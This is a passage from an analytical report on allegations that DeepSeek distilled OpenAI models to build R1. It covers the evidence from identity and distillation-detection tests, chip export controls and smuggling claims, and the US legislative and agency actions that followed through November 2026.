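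A model has no memory of its training, so this answer is not a confession. A model predicts likely text, and on the web of 2023 and 2024 the words "I am an AI language model" were very often followed by a mention of OpenAI. R1's base model could have learned the phrase from those pages. Lee and colleagues give this explanation for similar answers from a Qwen base model, and add that models also generate false claims about themselves.

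The test results support an innocent explanation at least as well as they support distillation. R1 falsely claimed to be a GPT or Claude model, or to come from the companies behind them, in 29% of attempts. The figure fell to 5% when only prompts without words related to identity were counted. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, from the American company Meta, also made false claims in 29% of attempts, and tuning reduced this to 8%. Microsoft designed its Phi-4 model to learn from GPT's outputs, yet Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft as its developer, at times together with OpenAI. The test seems to measure how carefully a developer has trained a model to identify itself correctly.

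The same researchers also had a model rate how similar various models' maths answers were to those of o1-preview, the first public version of o1, on a scale from 1 to 5. R1 scored 4.68, slightly above OpenAI's own o1-mini and well above the final o1, which scored 4.50. But a high score is weak evidence of distillation. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama directly on R1's outputs, and that model's answers scored only 3.78 for similarity to R1's. Strong models may write similar solutions to the same maths problems.

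### Comparing R1 with an earlier relative

In July 2026, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a more careful test, which looked for traces of a teacher model in the probabilities a model assigns to text. Most of the team works at the University of California, Berkeley, but one author works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

Training a student on a teacher's text lowers its error on that text, and some of the improvement carries over to new text by the same teacher. The error alone is a poor guide, though, because some teachers write plain text that any model can predict. Rawat and colleagues therefore compare the student with an earlier relative, such as the base model it started from, and ask how much the error has fallen:

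score = ℓ(relative) − ℓ(student)

Here ℓ is a model's average error per token on the candidate teacher's text, using the same negative logarithm as in training. Suppose there are two candidates:

| Candidate teacher | Relative's error | Student's error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A is the more likely teacher because, compared with the earlier related model, the student has improved far more at predicting A's text than B's. A test using only the student's error would pick B, since that error is 0.60 on B's text and 0.80 on A's, but the earlier model was already good at predicting B's text.

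The researchers tested the method on seven models whose makers had openly distilled them from R1. Given ten candidate teachers, it ranked R1 first every time. In a separate experiment, it identified the teacher after a student model had trained on just 32 examples.

For R1, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. QwQ-32B-Preview is an openly available reasoning model that Alibaba released two months before R1. If DeepSeek had learned from it, that would fit OpenAI's claim about open-source models. The researchers published R1's scores only as a graph and gave no yes-or-no verdict on whether R1 had been distilled from o1.

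They also ran a second test, based on a quirk of o1 and its successor o3, which use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, such as typographic bullets. The researchers took o1's answers and replaced each of these characters with a plain code. If a model has learned o1's habits, this change should make the text harder for it to predict, relative to its earlier relative. They measured the increase in error:

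| Model tested | Increase in error |
| --- | --- |
| Four models the researchers distilled from o1 | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Nine models they did not expect to be distilled from o1 or o3 | −0.073 to 0.037 |
| R1 | 0.937 |

R1's result is far too large to be chance, but it is also about 13 times the highest figure for a model that really had learned from o1, which is a reason for caution. The choice of relative is probably the cause. The researchers compared R1 with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older model with 16 billion weights to R1's 671 billion, but compared the undistilled models with much closer relatives. Anything R1 learned that the older model had not, including how to handle unusual characters, could add to the gap. The choice of relative made a large difference in the researchers' tests of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, whose figure was 0.83 with a very old relative and 0.32 with a close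 one. Testing a large model that nobody distilled from o1 against an equally distant relative would help check this explanation.

The ranking is also weakened by its use of DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older relative of R1, for comparison. That model came out before reasoning models existed, so R1 should beat it easily on any text with long reasoning, whoever wrote it. The candidates also didn't include GPT-4 or GPT-4o. If R1's base model had absorbed GPT-4's answers from the web, as DeepSeek concedes it may have, o1 might have ranked high because it was the candidate most similar to GPT-4.

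The method also failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of its known students when the researchers removed R1's reasoning traces and kept only its final answers. OpenAI shows only summaries of o1's reasoning, so the method may underestimate o1's influence. That makes o1's high rank somewhat more notable but the ranking less reliable. The method assumes that the student had a single teacher and learned from its text in the last stage of training. R1's last stage was reinforcement learning, and if OpenAI's models only graded answers, R1 may contain little of their text for the method to detect.

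Rawat and colleagues call their results on R1 a "preliminary exploration" and warn against drawing definitive conclusions from them. The results are weak evidence that o1 influenced R1, but they add some support to OpenAI's claim about style because they come from a published method that others can repeat. They can't show whether any influence came through accounts that broke OpenAI's rules, an open model that had itself learned from o1, or text from the web.

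An accusation of distillation needs a known rate of false alarms. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short preliminary study, point out that existing methods give only scores or rankings. They propose training two groups of comparison models, 50 on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers, and checking which group the suspect model resembles. In tests with small models, this method caught every distilled suspect, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Applying it to R1 would be expensive, and the investigator would also need to know which questions DeepSeek had put to OpenAI's models, which are recorded in OpenAI's logs.

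## How did the report connect distillation with chip controls, and what policies followed?

The committee presented copying US models' capabilities and using restricted chips as two ways to get around US export controls. In its executive summary, it wrote that DeepSeek appeared to have used "stolen U.S. technology on the back of U.S. semiconductor chips". On this view, a customer's breach of OpenAI's terms concerns the government because export controls are meant to slow China's progress in AI and copying would speed it up. By December 2026, the US government had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, but penalties for distillation itself were still only proposals.

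The connection makes economic sense because export controls make computing power scarce in China, and a developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs needs less of it to reach a given level of capability. But the committee did not estimate how much computing power DeepSeek might have saved through distillation. The allegations about distillation and restricted chips are also partly alternative explanations for DeepSeek's success, since a company with plenty of restricted chips has less need to copy.

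### The evidence about chips

The 60,000 Nvidia chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate are of four types, which the US restricted at different times:

| Chip | Estimated number | When the US restricted sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 10,000 | August to October 2022 |
| H100 | 10,000 | August to October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 |

Half of these chips are H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. Nvidia could sell them freely in China until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed a license. The committee's report came out a week later and still recommended extending controls to the H20. High-Flyer built its A100 cluster before the 2022 restrictions, and Nvidia legally sold the H800 in China until October 2023.

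The 10,000 H100s, a sixth of the total, are the only chips on the list that Nvidia could never freely sell to China. Even they would not prove smuggling, because the estimate covers chips DeepSeek could "access", and at the time a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in a foreign data center without breaking export rules.

DeepSeek says it trained its models on far fewer chips: 2,048 H800s for DeepSeek-V3 and 512 for the training that turned the base model into R1. In the revised R1 paper, it also acknowledges using A100s for preparatory experiments. If these figures are right, DeepSeek didn't need H100s for the training runs it describes. It might still have had some for other purposes, such as failed experiments or serving customers.

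The committee's account of arrests in Singapore goes further than its sources. It wrote that the authorities had charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek". But the Reuters headline it cites describes fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused the men of misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. In another Reuters headline in the endnotes, a minister says only that the servers "may contain" Nvidia chips. The endnotes also cite a headline from the technology site Tom's Hardware that names DeepSeek as the buyer, but this is a news report rather than a criminal charge.

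The committee was also suspicious because Nvidia attributed a large share of its revenue to Singapore but shipped few chips there. Nvidia replied that it reports revenue by customers' billing addresses, and that the chips went elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan. This explains the gap, but a billing address in Singapore could still conceal a Chinese buyer.

American officials have since made stronger claims. In June 2025, an unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies to get more. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026, another unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a newer model on Blackwell chips, which are more advanced and which the US barred from export to China. The Commerce Department investigation that the committee mentioned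 does not seem to have produced a public finding against DeepSeek. Large-scale smuggling is plausible. The Next Web reported that prosecutors brought charges in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China, involving a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, but that case doesn't show where DeepSeek got its chips.

### What the committee recommended

Eight of the ten recommendations in the report's first group concern export controls. They include more money for enforcement, rewards for whistleblowers, and chips that can verify their own location. The other two would have a federal agency write security standards to protect AI developers against distillation and model theft, and would bar Chinese models from federal procurement and government devices. In a second group, the report recommends that agencies monitor China's progress and prepare for sudden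 advances.

None of the recommendations would punish distillation. In 2025 the committee wanted American companies to defend themselves better, and the demand for penalties came later. These are the main measures that followed:

| Measure | Date | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Adversarial AI Act | June 2025 | Bill, not passed as of October 2026 |
| Limits on DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems | December 2025 | Law |
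| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | April 2026 | Bill that a House committee advanced |
| White House memorandum on distillation | April 2026 | Executive policy, not a statute |
| Advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI | September 2026 | Advice to companies |
| Order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies | July 2026, made public in October | Binding on those agencies |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access to chips | November 2026 | Regulation |
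| Joint House report on Chinese models | November 2026 | Recommendations |

The Trump administration at first loosened chip controls, contrary to what the committee wanted. In the summer of 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again in return for a share of the revenue, and in December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200.

The committee got part of what it proposed on remote access. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips over the internet (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). In 2025 the committee had also asked for controls on remote access to *models* trained on American chips. It is hard to credit the report with the rule, though, because the House had already passed a bill on remote access to chips in September 2024.

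### Removing DeepSeek from government systems

Efforts to keep DeepSeek off government devices also began before the report. Two House members introduced a bill to do this on 7 February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). South Korea restricted the service on government computers the same month.

The No Adversarial AI Act is more closely connected to the report. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced it in the House about ten weeks after publishing *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The bill would turn their procurement recommendation into law for AI from China and other adversaries. In October 2026, Moolenaar was still describing what it would do "if passed" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

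By then the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had acted only against DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) describes an order dated 24 July 2026 that the government published on 20 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, along with other companies' products built on them. Agencies can request an exception within 60 days of the order. Counted from 24 July, that period ended four weeks before the order was published. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

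DHS justified the order on grounds of data and security, not distillation. It warned that officials' prompts could reach the Chinese state, that DeepSeek's iPhone app had critical vulnerabilities, and that the models might contain malware. The concern about data applies mainly to DeepSeek's own service, but the order also covers downloaded models, which an agency can run on its own computers without sending anything to China.

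There is some documentary evidence that the committee influenced this order. Bot Mutiny found that the order's footnotes cite a "House select committee report", though they don't identify which one. If DHS meant *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the report helped support the order, but through its findings about data. Moolenaar also mentioned the 2025 investigation when he welcomed the order, but this was a politician's claim to credit and doesn't show what persuaded DHS.

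### From defenses to penalties

In the spring of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic published new accusations, Congress began to focus on punishment. Mahmood and others testified at a Select Committee hearing on 16 April. According to The Edge Singapore, the committee wanted the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage". By then the committee was also looking beyond smuggling, having concluded that China bought many advanced chips lawfully and used cloud computing to get around controls on others.

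A bill by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models. The government could then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or sanctioning them under a 1977 law on economic emergencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a similar bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require regular assessments of the problem and a public list of offenders, and would allow sanctions against them. The White House issued its memorandum the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

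The 2025 report played some part in this, because advocates of penalties cited it. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites the committee's conclusion about DeepSeek, as Mahmood did at the hearing. But newer events probably mattered more. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argued that Moonshot AI's release of its Kimi K3 model had made it urgent to settle a policy debate that had gone unresolved for a year. R1 was 18 months old by then.

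Despite the threat of sanctions, the government had not put any company on the blacklist over distillation as of mid-October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile changed its product, for instance by restricting customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation. Such edits can help customers extract its models' reasoning.

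### The September 2026 advisory

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, made the accusation themselves. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers. The agencies write that the six companies extracted "billions of tokens" from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That claim is hedged, and it is weaker than saying that the government directed the extraction.

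The agencies state as fact that DeepSeek has distilled American models since at least late 2024 to create training data for its own models, including R1. This is a stronger claim than the committee's "highly likely". The agencies may have seen company logs or intelligence that the public has not, but they don't present such evidence in their account of DeepSeek, and their list of the models it copied creates a problem.

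The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen or so models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of these models came out after R1's release on 20 January 2025:

| Model on the agencies' list | Release |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
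| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

DeepSeek can't have used Claude 3.7 to train the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, but they don't say so. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't fit the stated period, and o1, which OpenAI says DeepSeek was first to replicate, is not on the list. The advisory is therefore better evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models at some point than that it used them to build the original R1.

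The agencies also call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' AI development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale alone can't establish this, because it doesn't show how well the models would perform without the copied data.

For American companies, the advisory comes closest to the security standards the committee had requested. It recommends but does not require that they look for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would make the stolen data less useful, but customers who were wrongly suspected would also get worse answers without knowing it.

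### The joint House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Their investigation began in April and its scope included potential unauthorized distillation, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

The committees' third finding now covered China's whole AI industry. It begins, "Much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and adds that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. These companies can explain why they use Chinese models, but they are unlikely to know how the developers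 trained them. On training, the committees had the September advisory, conversations with American AI developers, and classified briefings. Some of the evidence may be in the report's classified annex, but the public case for the finding draws heavily on earlier accusations.

The committees propose to "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" in a section that takes up about one page of a 50-page report. Most of their recommendations address other issues. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists an American program to build open models, a record of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. These are nonbinding recommendations to Congress and the government.

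### Is distillation a security threat?

The case for treating distillation as a security problem is strongest where a few months matter. The joint House report says that the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, released an open model that could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The three agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. If distillation helped Z.AI catch up, American companies' work shortened the time banks and hospitals had to prepare. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and the House committees estimate that removing its safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars of computing.

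Companies may be unable to stop this on their own. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that private defenses can't solve the coordination problem between companies or make distillation costly enough to deter distillers. A distiller blocked by OpenAI can move to another provider, and only a government can impose sanctions. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) tries to distinguish this conduct from ordinary engineering by defining "adversarial distillation" as large-scale extraction through unauthorized access on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction.

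But this definition of unauthorized access includes getting around a *contractual* control. An American startup and a Chinese one could break the same clause, and only the Chinese one would count as a security threat. That distinction is defensible if the danger lies in who ends up with the capability, but then the argument depends little on the breach itself. CNAS acknowledges that developers of open models, including the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, also use distillation.

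Enforcement is also difficult. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Broadband Breakfast that finding unauthorized distillation among legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (*Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*), though he thought American labs could do better by sharing information. Distillers can also avoid the labs by buying other people's conversations with the labs' models, a route Martindale (2026) calls elusive in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

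The largest disagreement is over how much of Chinese developers' progress distillation explains. IAPS puts the lag between leading Chinese open models and the American frontier at about eight months in 2026, and thinks distillation probably helps keep it that short. Mahmood cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The two figures may not be comparable, but if they are, the gap has not closed during two years of alleged copying. A defender of penalties could answer that the gap would have widened without copying, because American progress sped up. R1-Zero was trained without worked examples, which suggests that Chinese developers can do a good deal without copying, and Chinese companies also have their own engineers and lawfully purchased chips. Penalties might slow them, but probably by less than the House committees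 suggest.

### Beijing's response

China's government has mainly objected to American restrictions. Bot Mutiny reported that after the DHS order, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. A month earlier, according to Martindale, China's government had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Neither statement establishes whether DeepSeek distilled American models. The threat gives the United States a reason for restraint, and Chan had suggested in the spring that President Trump might not want to upset relations before a planned meeting with President Xi Jinping.

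Beijing may also now be able to retaliate by restricting foreign access to Chinese AI models, an option it didn't have when R1 came out. American companies now build products on these models, and the House committees cite reports that China has considered doing this with its most advanced ones.
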